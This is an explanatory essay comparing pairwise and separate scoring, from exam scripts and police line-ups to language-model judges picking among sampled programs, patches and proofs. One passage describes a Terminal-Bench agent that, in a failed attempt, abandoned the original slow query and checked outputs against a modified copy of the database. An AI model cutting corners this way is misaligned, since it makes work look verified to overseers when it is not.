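However, this finding only partly applies to correct and incorrect answers. Loudness is a position on a continuum, and nothing in a tone determines what number a listener should give it. An answer often does contain what is needed to judge it. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can reject 7 × 8 = 54 without seeing another answer. The experiments on tones are therefore a better guide to rating an answer out of 10 than to finding a mistake in it.

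### Comparative judgement of examination scripts

Examination boards and schools have tried comparison on a large scale. In comparative judgement, examiners see two students' answers, called scripts, and decide which is better instead of giving each a mark. After many decisions by several examiners, the Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a score for each script. The examiners don't have to judge every pair. With 100 scripts there are 4,950 possible pairs, but 500 comparisons are enough for each script to appear ten times on average.

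Researchers usually report how reliable the resulting scores are, meaning how much of their variation reflects real differences between scripts instead of measurement error. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the standard formula:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8)/4, or 0.80. A more direct check is to split the examiners into two groups at random, compute scores from each group's decisions, and correlate the two sets of scores.

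Reliability rises with the number of comparisons, quickly at first and then slowly. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed the raw decisions from 101 sets of judgements, most of them in education. The median reliability was 0.91 by the formula and 0.79 when they split the examiners into two halves and compared the results. The split-half figure is lower partly because each half has only half the data.

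These numbers can mislead if a computer chooses each pair based on earlier results. Adaptive systems match scripts that have done about equally well, because comparing a very good script with a very bad one reveals little. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. This could happen because a script that wins its first few contests by luck gets a high provisional score, so the system matches it mostly with other lucky winners. It rarely meets the unlucky losers, though those contests might have corrected the ranking, and each further win counts as a win over a strong opponent. The scores therefore spread out, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences between the scripts.

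Even an accurate reliability figure measures agreement, not correctness. *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Hamilton, 2021) reviews a study by Ian Jones and Lara Alcock that illustrates this. Calculus students wrote a page about the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of a function that follows different rules in different parts of the plane. Three groups then compared the answers for conceptual understanding: the students, a group of experts, and nine social science students who had taken no mathematics since the age of about 16.

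The novices had the highest reliability, at 0.97, against 0.93 and 0.89 for two groups of experts. Yet their scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the students' scores. The system paired scripts adaptively, which probably inflated the 0.97. Still, judges who couldn't follow the mathematics evidently agreed on something, perhaps neatness, length or fluent writing. The system sometimes showed students their own answer by accident, and they chose it as the better one all 29 times. The researchers removed those decisions.

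Comparison agreed much more closely with conventional marking in another study that Hamilton reviews, by Jones, Swan and Pollitt. Examiners compared whole scripts from a traditional school mathematics examination, and the resulting order correlated at 0.91 with the order from an ordinary mark scheme. They did this without reading everything. Some looked only at the questions they thought most revealing, others at the first few or the longest, and they felt uneasy about the unfairness to candidates. Mark schemes for mathematics are largely lists of checkable steps, so comparison reproduced the results of a check that already worked. Hamilton advises against replacing ordinary mathematics marking with comparison, since moderated marking is already very reliable, but sees more use for comparison on open-ended questions.

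Hamilton also describes a study by Jones and Chris Wheadon in which pupils aged 13 to 15 put seven fractions in order of size and explained their method. The pupils and a group of experts judged the answers both in pairs and one at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparisons were very reliable, but the single scores were very unreliable. The order of the fractions (1/25, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 2/5, 3/4, 8/10) can be checked against a key in seconds, so it was presumably the quality of the explanations that the judges struggled to score from 0 to 100.

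### Is the gain only that of marking several times?

Comparative judgement usually collects ten or more decisions about each script, while an ordinary examination script gets one mark from one person. A fair test has to separate the effect of comparing from the effect of asking more people. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the two effects using 150 English essays that 17 examiners had each marked in the usual way. A different group had compared the same essays in pairs, making an average of 13.4 decisions per essay.

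Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with an artificial one based on marks. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, the researchers chose as the winner whichever essay the first marker had given the higher mark, breaking ties at random. They then fed the artificial decisions into the same statistical model. The number of decisions, the pairs and the analysis stayed the same, so any remaining difference had to come from whether an examiner had compared the essays or marked them separately.

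Essays have no answer key, so the researchers checked how well the scores correlated with the students' results in English Language work done at school and in English Literature. They also tested marks adjusted for each examiner's average and spread, which removes differences in strictness.

| Method | Decisions or marks per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation, Language | Correlation, Literature |
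|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

In this study, comparison easily beat a single mark, but the artificial comparisons did as well as the real ones. Placing two essays side by side didn't help examiners see which was better. The gain came from pooling many people's decisions and cancelling out their differences in strictness, both of which can also be done with separate marks.

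The table also shows how much information a choice discards. About thirteen marks per essay, reduced to wins and losses, did no better than the average of two adjusted marks, and worse than the average of seventeen. Comparing two essays took three and a half minutes, while marking one took about seven. Even so, the comparisons took about as much examiner time in total as marking every essay three times, and were only about as informative as marking each essay twice.

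This seems to contradict the crowd experiments. Both studies turned separate scores into choices and compared them with direct choices. Direct choices were clearly better for the crowd workers but not for the examiners, most likely because the examiners had a scale they could use. The examiners were experienced, had a detailed mark scheme and spent several minutes on each essay, while the workers had to estimate miles or hertz with nothing to guide them, for 20 cents. If so, comparison helps most when the judge has no settled standard, and training or a good mark scheme can remove much of its advantage. Benton and Gallacher's test was also less sensitive. They looked only at pooled scores for fewer than 130 students, so they could easily have missed a small improvement in single decisions.

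Some researchers have attributed part of the advantage of comparative judgement to what they call "fancy statistics". *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* tested this by reanalysing published studies with simple raw scores in place of the statistical model. The raw scores were less reliable and less valid in about a fifth of cases. The model therefore helps sometimes, but it usually isn't what makes comparative judgement work.

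If the real advantage of comparison is speed, a quicker way of marking might do just as well. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a simplified scheme for English essays. Examiners ordinarily pick a level for each skill and then an exact mark within that level, but under the simplified scheme they pick only the level. This cut the time per essay from about nine minutes to three, while comparing two essays took a little under four.

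With three examiners per essay, the simplified marks correlated at 0.71 with the students' marks on a similar essay, and marking 1,000 essays this way would take about 157 hours. Comparison reached the same correlation with ten decisions per essay, which would take 304 hours. Ordinary marking by one examiner would take 149 hours, and its correlation was between 0.60 and 0.64. Each method had its own set of 150 essays, so that examiners would not speed up on essays they had already read. The differences in correlation between the new methods were not statistically significant, but comparison would take nearly twice as long as simplified marking. Per hour of work, a rough absolute judgement from several people was at least as good as comparison.

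### Police line-ups, where the right answer may be missing

In all of these experiments, one of the two items really was larger, older or better. In a police line-up, however, the culprit may not be present. A line-up contains one suspect and several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. The right response is to pick the suspect if he committed the crime and to pick nobody if he didn't.

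In a simultaneous line-up, the witness sees everyone at once. The psychologist Gary Wells argued in the 1980s that this encourages a relative judgement, in which the witness looks for the person who most resembles the culprit compared with the others. This works well when the culprit is present, but because someone always looks the most like him, it leads the witness to pick an innocent person when he is absent.

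Wells tested the idea in *What Do We Know About Eyewitness Identification?* (1993) by removing the culprit from a line-up of six without replacing him. When the culprit was there, 54% of witnesses picked him, 25% picked someone else and 21% picked nobody. If the witnesses who picked the culprit had used an absolute standard that only he met, about 75% of witnesses should have picked nobody once he was gone, but only 32% did. The other 68% picked an innocent person, and the share who picked one particular innocent man rose from 13% to 38%.

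This is strong evidence that many witnesses pick the best available face, but it doesn't prove that they ignore absolute standards. A witness with a low standard would behave much the same, since the second-best face might also meet it. Instructions can change that standard. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism for *Eyewitness Identification: Lineup Instructions and the Absence of the Offender* (1981), then showed some witnesses a line-up without the vandal. 78% of them picked somebody when the instructions implied that he was there, compared with 33% when the instructions made clear that he might be absent.

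Sequential line-ups were meant to remove the comparison. The witness sees one person at a time and has to say yes or no before seeing the next, so the witness can't look at everyone before choosing the person most like the culprit. The witness can still make some comparison with earlier faces from memory. Rod Lindsay and Wells compared the two procedures in *Improving Eyewitness Identifications From Lineups* (1985), again with a staged crime.

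| Line-up | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: witness picks the culprit | 58% | 50% |
| Culprit absent: witness picks the innocent suspect | 43% | 17% |

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the police suspect the right person. If half of 1,000 line-ups contain the culprit, witnesses identify 290 culprits and 215 innocent suspects with the simultaneous procedure, compared with 250 culprits and 85 innocent suspects with the sequential one. If 90% contain the culprit, witnesses using the sequential procedure identify 72 fewer culprits and only 26 fewer innocent suspects.

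The 43% also shows that this line-up was far from fair. If six people match the culprit equally well, each will be chosen only about 17% of the time, even if every witness picks someone. The innocent suspect stood out, and looking for the best match does most harm when that happens.

Later studies found the same pattern, but both effects were smaller. In *Seventy-Two Tests of the Sequential Lineup Superiority Effect* (2011), Steblay, Dysart and Wells separately analysed the 27 tests that tried both procedures with the culprit both present and absent. Sequential line-ups reduced correct picks by 8 percentage points when the culprit was present and mistaken picks by 22 points when the culprit was absent. By then, many police forces in the United States had adopted the sequential procedure.

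Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted objected that such figures can't show which procedure is better. If people are just more reluctant to say yes in a sequential line-up, they will make fewer correct picks and fewer mistaken ones without telling guilty from innocent any better. The usual summary, the ratio of correct to mistaken picks of the suspect, has the same fault. A witness with d′ = 1 who judges a single suspect with a pass mark of 0.5 picks 69% of guilty suspects and 31% of innocent ones, a ratio of 2.2. Raising the pass mark to 1.5 lowers those figures to 31% and 7% but raises the ratio to 4.6. The witness's memory is no better, and the witness now misses more than half of the guilty suspects picked before.

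*Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012) used witnesses' confidence ratings to draw an ROC curve for each lineup procedure. The first point on the curve counts only the most confident picks of the suspect, and each later point adds less confident ones. If two procedures differ only in caution, their points fall on the same curve. In three experiments, the sequential procedure appeared worse at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones.

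Wixted and Mickes later suggested why seeing everyone together might help. Suppose the witness remembers a young man with a beard and a narrow face. The police will have chosen fillers who are young and bearded, so those features can't distinguish the culprit from anyone else. A witness who sees all six faces together notices this and concentrates on the features that differ, while a witness who sees one face at a time may give too much weight to the beard. Comparing two similar programs can lead a judge to the line that matters in the same way.

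Wells, Smalarz and Smith replied in 2015 that these ROC curves don't measure how well witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent. The curves include only picks of the suspect. If a procedure moves mistaken picks from an innocent suspect to the fillers, its curve improves even though witnesses make just as many mistakes. Wixted and Mickes answer that this is what the police need to know, because fillers don't go to prison when witnesses pick them. Someone choosing among several computer programs has no such protection, because no one has marked any of the wrong programs as harmless in advance.

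A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in *Identifying the Culprit* (2014). It considered ROC analysis an improvement on the older ratio but did not find the evidence strong enough to recommend either procedure over the other.

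## Does comparison help a language model pick out its own correct answer?

People gained most from comparison when they had no settled standard to judge by. A language model that gives fifteen of sixteen programs full marks seems to lack one too. Checking its own work adds another difficulty, because the misreading that led the model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. Singh and colleagues tested whether comparison helps under these conditions, without letting the model run code or consult an answer key.

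### How the answers compete

Of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen answers, the method compares between 16 and 48, depending on the budget. For each pair, the model reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and rates the correctness of each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the gap between the ratings sets the weight of the result:

weight = gap / 9, or 0.1 if that is larger

An answer's weighted win rate is the total weight of its wins plus half the weight of its ties, divided by the total weight of all its results. A wider gap in scores gets more weight because it is taken as a sign that the model is sure of its judgement. Suppose the answer is a program that beats one rival 9 to 3, loses to another 5 to 6 and ties with a third at 8 each. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.1, so its win rate is (0.67 + 0.05) / 0.88, or about 0.82. If every result counted equally, it would be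 0.5.

The method compares answers in two phases. In the first, it pairs the answers at random, then matches each one with a second opponent that has a similar win rate so far, so every answer is compared at least twice. In the second, it ranks the answers and works down the list, pairing each answer with whichever of the next eight has the closest win rate. It then updates the ranking and repeats until it has used all the comparisons it is allowed. Swiss-system chess tournaments and the adaptive systems for exam scripts choose opponents in much the same way.

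On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, the model GPT-OSS-20B picked a correct program 76.3% of the time with adaptive pairing and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems. The benchmark's own tests decide whether the chosen program is correct, so this result avoids a problem with examination scores, which adaptive pairing can make look more reliable than they are.

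### How much comparison gained

In the pointwise version, the model rated each answer once, on its own, on the same scale from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest score was selected. The table shows how much better the comparisons did than these ratings. CodeContests is another set of competitive programming problems, HMMT is a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of reported bugs in real Python projects.

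| Benchmark | Problems | Model | Gain over separate scores | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 points | 12 |
| CodeContests | 165 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 points | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 points | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 points | 12 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 points | 3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 points | 2 |
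| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 points | 15 |

Comparison did better in every row. The seemingly large HMMT gains amount to two or three problems, so the programming results provide most of the evidence.

On SWE-bench Lite, the model wrote eight patches (proposed changes to the code) for each fault. It judged them from only the fault description and the patches, without seeing the rest of the project. The model picked a working patch for 33.3% of the faults when it compared patches and for 28.3% when it scored them separately. Always taking the first patch gave 26.3%. Separate scoring may have done so little better than this because ties often resulted in the first patch being chosen. Singh and colleagues print three examples in which the model chose correctly by comparison but not by scoring, and in all three, scoring had led it to pick the first patch.

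One of these faults made a plotting program fail when it saved a chart with a draggable legend or annotation. The highest-scoring patch fixed only legends. When the model compared patches, it chose one that changed the code shared by legends and annotations. In a fourth example comparison did worse than scoring, and the model chose an elaborate patch across two files over a correct one of a few lines.

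Harder problems left more room for improvement. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, a single answer from GPT-OSS-20B was correct 99.3% of the time. On the hard ones, a single answer was correct 40.2% of the time, and 48 comparisons raised this to 63.9%. The gain on medium problems was 15.4 points. These gains are measured against picking an answer at random, so scoring each answer separately might have achieved part of them too.

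### Full marks for twelve programs

The problem about groups and elements shows what happens when scores saturate, meaning most answers get the top mark. The program receives a list of group sizes and a list of elements. For each group, it must find the first element that divides the group's size. With 100,000 groups and 100,000 elements, the slow program that tries every combination can need ten billion divisions. The program chosen by comparison finds the divisors of each group's size. This takes about 316 trial divisions for a size of 100,000, or about 32 million for 100,000 such groups.

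Four of the sixteen programs were correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rated each program separately and gave 10 out of 10 to twelve of them, three correct and nine wrong. It gave the other correct program a 3. Choosing at random among the twelve top-rated programs would find a correct one 25% of the time, the same as choosing at random among all sixteen, so the scores did not improve the selection. The tie rule happened to pick the slow program.

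More generally, suppose there are c correct and w wrong answers, and the top score goes to a share p of the correct ones and a share q of the wrong ones. A random pick among the leaders is then right with probability

pc / (pc + qw)

Here p and q are both 75%, so they cancel and leave c / (c + w), which is the chance of success without a judge. If the model had given full marks to all four correct programs and only half of the wrong ones, the chance of success would have been 4 in 10.

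Separate scores can also fail when there is no tie. On one problem, only one of sixteen programs was correct. The model scored it 8 and gave a wrong program 10, but when the model compared programs in pairs, the correct one won every match that counted.

Another example is weaker evidence for comparison. The task is to cut a list at two points so that the counts of distinct numbers in the three parts add up to the largest possible total. When programs were scored separately, the two that passed the tests got a 3 and a 4, and one that failed got a 6. Comparison chose one of the two that passed. But the list can have 300,000 entries, and the chosen program, as printed, tries every pair of cutting points, about 45 billion for the longest lists. It could have passed only if the tests contained no long lists, or if the program that ran differed from the printed one. The low scores may have reflected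 a real fault that the tests missed.

### Better judgements, or just more of them?

Scoring 16 answers once takes 16 model calls and judges each answer once. Making 48 comparisons takes three times as many calls and judges each answer six times on average. The gain could therefore come from averaging out noise and breaking ties, as it did for the essay examiners, rather than from seeing two answers side by side.

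Singh and colleagues ran a test with equal numbers of calls, but they gave the pointwise judge more answers instead of more ratings per answer. Writing 32 answers and scoring each once takes 64 calls, as does writing 16 answers and making 48 comparisons. Across the programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with scores and 45% with comparisons.

Generating more answers helps little when the judge gives many of them the top score. If the group problem had included 32 programs in the same proportions, 24 would have tied for first place and 6 of those would have been correct, which is still 25%. A fairer use of the extra calls would be to score each of the 16 answers several times and average the scores. Scores of 10, 10 and 7 average 9, so repeated scoring can break a tie if the ratings vary from call to call. The researchers describe no such test.

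*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports the effect of repeated scoring on 500 chat prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If repeated scoring helps as little with code, comparison would keep most of its lead there, but results from chat aren't enough to establish that.

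### Ties in two other studies

In that study's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. About two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied. Nearly every prompt had a tie for first place, since that requires only two of the four answers to share the top score, so the scores rarely identified a single best answer.

The study measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

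recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is an average quality. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the pick is random, so its expected quality is 0.74 and recovery is zero. Across the 5,000 prompts, selecting by GPT-5's separate scores gave a recovery of 21% and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four.

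Comparisons helped in the larger tests and hurt in the smaller, stricter ones. On 3,741 of the prompts, picking winners from whatever comparisons were available raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, although almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When the judge made all six, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used about twice as much text. These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores were already so good that they left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain why comparisons did worse for GPT-4.1-mini, since its separate scores were poor.

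None of these experiments measured correctness, but the study also includes 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong. With four answers to each problem, 37% of pairs tied, and recovery was about 32%. Ties therefore also occur with checkable answers, but the study ran no comparisons on these problems, so it doesn't show that comparing would fix them.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested scoring and comparing against a known true value, using LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program must land a spacecraft on a pad. Two Gemini models read 2,046 short descriptions of what happened in different attempts from a given moment onwards. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked whole groups. The simulator's reward from that moment onwards determined which attempt had gone better. In the table, each tie counts as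 half right.

| Judge | Separate scores | Pairs | Group rankings | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger model, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking but slightly worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so nearly half received one of two scores. In its group rankings, only 2.7% of pairs were tied.

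Comparison helped most, by 10 to 15 points, when one attempt was clearly better than the other, so the separate scores had missed differences that the models could detect easily. Comparison did not help with the closest cases, where every method was near chance.

None of these accuracies is high, partly because the reward included something the models weren't told about. In many attempts that ran out of time, the craft was standing motionless on both legs but got no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. A model that judged this a successful landing was following the stated goal but was still marked down. The rankings were almost always right when one craft had crashed and the other had not.

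### Could a finer score close the gap?

If comparison helps only by breaking ties, scoring each answer separately on a finer scale should work just as well. The published figures allow a rough check. If a finer scale ordered the tied pairs as accurately as the original scale ordered the rest, its overall accuracy would equal the original accuracy on untied pairs. This assumption is generous to the finer scale, because the tied pairs are probably harder.

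For Flash, half the pairs tied and overall accuracy was 55.3%, which implies about 61% accuracy on the untied pairs. The table lists accuracy on untied pairs for the other judges, including QwQ-32B from CodeJudgeBench.

| Judge | Task | Tied pairs | Accuracy on untied pairs | Accuracy when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Programs | 47% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Chat answers | 60% | 75% | 81% |
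| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Landings | 47% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Landings | 50% | 61% | 66% |

For QwQ-32B, breaking ties alone could produce a larger advantage than comparison actually showed. For GPT-5, a gap of about 6 points would remain even under the generous assumption. The Gemini models have smaller gaps, and Yu had them judge each pair in both orders, which may explain some of the difference. Comparison probably does more than break ties for some judges, but the evidence is weakest for code.

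A finer scale in the prompt won't produce a finer score if the model keeps using the same few values. There is a way round this. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An ordinary judge outputs one of these tokens and the rest of the information is lost. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead average over the probabilities:

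score = the sum of (probability of each score × its value)

Suppose a model rates answer A as 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and rates answer B as 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but A has the higher average, 4.9 against 4.6. The researchers use a scale of twenty letters, repeat the judgement several times and average over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output is right, and whether its logs are free of errors.

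One example comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. The agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the outputs matched. In the failed attempt, it gave up on the original query twice, then ran that query on a modified copy of the database. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the problem but described it mildly, and usually gave both attempts the same mark.

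In 100 repeated judgements on a five-point scale, the printed scores favoured the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging over the same five levels favoured the successful attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. With twenty levels, the split was 77 to 23. Averaging therefore turned many ties into right decisions and a smaller number into wrong ones.

In a larger sample of Terminal-Bench attempts, averaging reduced ties from 26.7% to zero. A single averaged judgement was about as accurate as the mean of sixteen printed ones, at around 75%. Using sixteen averaged judgements raised accuracy to 77.5%.

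This method still compares answers in pairs, since the prompt contains both attempts and asks for a score for each. The 26.7% of ties also came from scores given side by side, so showing a judge both answers does not prevent ties by itself. To choose among several attempts, Kwok and colleagues first arrange them in a ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare the leaders with all the others. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each pair of scores into shares of a win, so a clear result counts for more than a narrow one. Since the scores run from 0 to 1, even the widest possible gap gives the winner only 73% of the win.

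With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more tasks. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. Because one model judged another's work, the result is weak evidence about self-checking, but it shows that a weaker judge can help a stronger model.

In another experiment, Kwok and colleagues compared their method with scoring each answer separately and with the tournament of Singh and colleagues. AIME is another mathematics competition, and N is the number of answers to each problem.

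| Method | Budget | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | none | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| One answer at a time, printed score | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Two answers together, printed scores | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| Two answers together, averaged scores | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Simple separate scores produced most of the improvement over no selection on SWE-bench Lite and AIME, and about half of it on HMMT. Comparing answers in pairs added 1 to 3 points on the first two benchmarks and almost 10 on HMMT. Averaging then added 2 points on SWE-bench Lite, 4 on AIME and none on HMMT. The budgets and tournaments also differed, so these gains can't be attributed to a single change.

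The table lacks the test that would settle the matter, which is to score one answer at a time and average the scores. If that did as well as the last row, developers could get the benefit without a tournament. The nearest evidence comes from robotics. Researchers averaged the score probabilities of RoboReward-8B, a model that rates videos of robots at work, over eight repeats, and its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. But this test combined averaging with repetition, and ratings that are closer to human ratings on average can still put two attempts at the same task in the wrong order.

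### A judge trained to compare

These judges were all general-purpose models following a prompt. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, had earlier trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge mathematics solutions in pairs. It reads two solutions, reasons about both in writing and labels each one correct or incorrect, so unlike a judge that must pick one, it can reject both.

The method selects a solution through a knockout tournament. It first groups the solutions by final answer, then pairs solutions from different groups. If the judge accepts only one solution in a pair, that one advances. If it accepts both, one advances at random, and if it rejects both, both are eliminated. The tournament ends when all the surviving solutions have the same final answer or only one solution is left.

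To make the training data, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge pairs of solutions to problems with known answers. They kept only judgements that correctly labelled both solutions, and further filtering left about 432,000. They then tested the trained judge on solutions from three other models, with 16, 32 or 64 solutions per problem. The table shows averages over these nine settings.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
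|---|---|---|
| Best reward model scoring solutions separately | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote on the final answer | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with a knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

Majority voting is a fairer baseline than the reward models, because the knockout also favours answers that many solutions share. If 30 of 64 solutions give the same final answer, that answer enters the tournament 30 times and can survive several mistaken judgements. The reward models lacked this advantage because each picked its highest-scoring solution. PairJudge RM led majority voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on OlympiadBench, where voting won in two of the nine settings.

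Another judge in the same test also read solutions in pairs, but it scored them without writing out its reasoning. It averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, below every reward model that scored solutions separately. Showing a judge two solutions is therefore not enough to make it choose well. Written reasoning and training on correctness may account for much of PairJudge RM's gain. Liu and colleagues report that PairJudge RM also beat a critic model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict, when both used the same amount of computation.

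As with the programming problems, comparison helped little where most answers were already correct. For solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers divided the MATH-500 problems into four groups by the share of wrong solutions. In the easiest group, all methods chose correctly every time. In the second hardest, two reward models each chose correctly on 62% of problems, and PairJudge RM did so on 89%. In the hardest, the reward models chose correctly on 7% and 14% of problems, and PairJudge RM on 22%. These scores were low because correct solutions were rare and some problems may have had none.

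## Why do studies of mathematical proofs disagree?

A proof written in ordinary language is either valid or not, but no test suite or answer key can settle which. Proof checkers can't yet settle it either, because they need the proof in formal language, and automatic translation still struggles with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary proofs (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*).

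Checking only the final answer can miss an invalid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by language models, graded by 13 people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. On problems with a final answer, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

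Mahdavi and colleagues took their estimate that human labels are about 90% accurate from this collection, but 90.4% is how often two experts agreed about the same proof. If each expert errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because someone had overlooked an error.

Three tests of proof selection from 2025 came to different conclusions about whether comparing proofs beats scoring them. They gave the two methods unequal help and measured success differently. They also used few problems, because expert grading is slow, so chance could have affected the results.

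### The three tests

Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose among them. It either judged proofs one at a time, as correct or incorrect or on a scale from 0 to 7, or compared them in a knockout or Swiss-system tournament. A random pick was correct 26% of the time, judging proofs one at a time reached about 36%, and the Swiss tournament reached 47%. On the 60 problems for which experts had graded all eight proofs, both tournaments beat both one-at-a-time methods by roughly 10 percentage points. The one-at-a-time methods stopped improving once there were about five proofs to choose from, while the tournaments kept improving. The Swiss tournament also did better than scoring on a larger set of 134 problems.

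*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found instead that scoring proofs one at a time worked better than comparing them in pairs. Its pointwise method, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, has it score each proof five times from 0 to 7, and takes the median. For each of 29 problems, ProofGrader chose one of sixteen proofs written by o3. Experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points out of 7, while always choosing the best proof would have earned 4.62. An all-pairs tournament and a knockout tournament, also with o3 as the judge, did worse than ProofGrader.

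Mahdavi and colleagues then tried to reconcile these results by running both methods on both sets of proofs, but neither method did consistently better. They averaged 32 pointwise judgements per proof, compared every pair in the tournaments, and repeated everything with eight random seeds.

| | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems × proofs | 60 × 8 | 29 × 16 | Both sets |
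| Judge | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B |
| Judgements per proof when scoring | 1 | 5 | 32 |
| Reference and marking scheme when scoring | No | Yes | Tried with and without |
| Result | Comparison ahead | Scoring ahead | No clear winner |

The single judgement in the first column is inferred from Dekoninck and colleagues' statement that the knockout, which takes seven comparisons, costs about as much as the correct-or-incorrect method.

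### How often the judge reads each proof

A judge that reads a proof only once misses much of what it could detect. Suppose it passes a correct proof 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If it judges each proof once and breaks ties at random, it picks the correct one 70% of the time. If it judges each proof 32 times, the correct one gets about 26 passes and the wrong one about 13, and the judge picks correctly more than 99% of the time. Real judges gain less, because they pass some wrong proofs more often than correct ones, and repetition makes them more likely to pick those wrong proofs.

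On a set of 60 problems, Mahdavi and colleagues found that proof selection improved as they added judgements, then levelled off at around 32 per proof. When they read the judgements, they saw that the model had often spotted a proof's mistake in at least one of them, but that a single judgement could easily have missed it.

This probably explains part of the tournaments' lead in the Open Proof Corpus, but not all of it. The knockout also used few judgements, and it still clearly beat scoring. In the later test, scoring eight proofs took 256 judgements while comparing all the pairs took 28, so tying with scoring is a fairly good result for comparison. Comparison may get more out of each call to the model, and scoring may catch up when the judge can make many calls.

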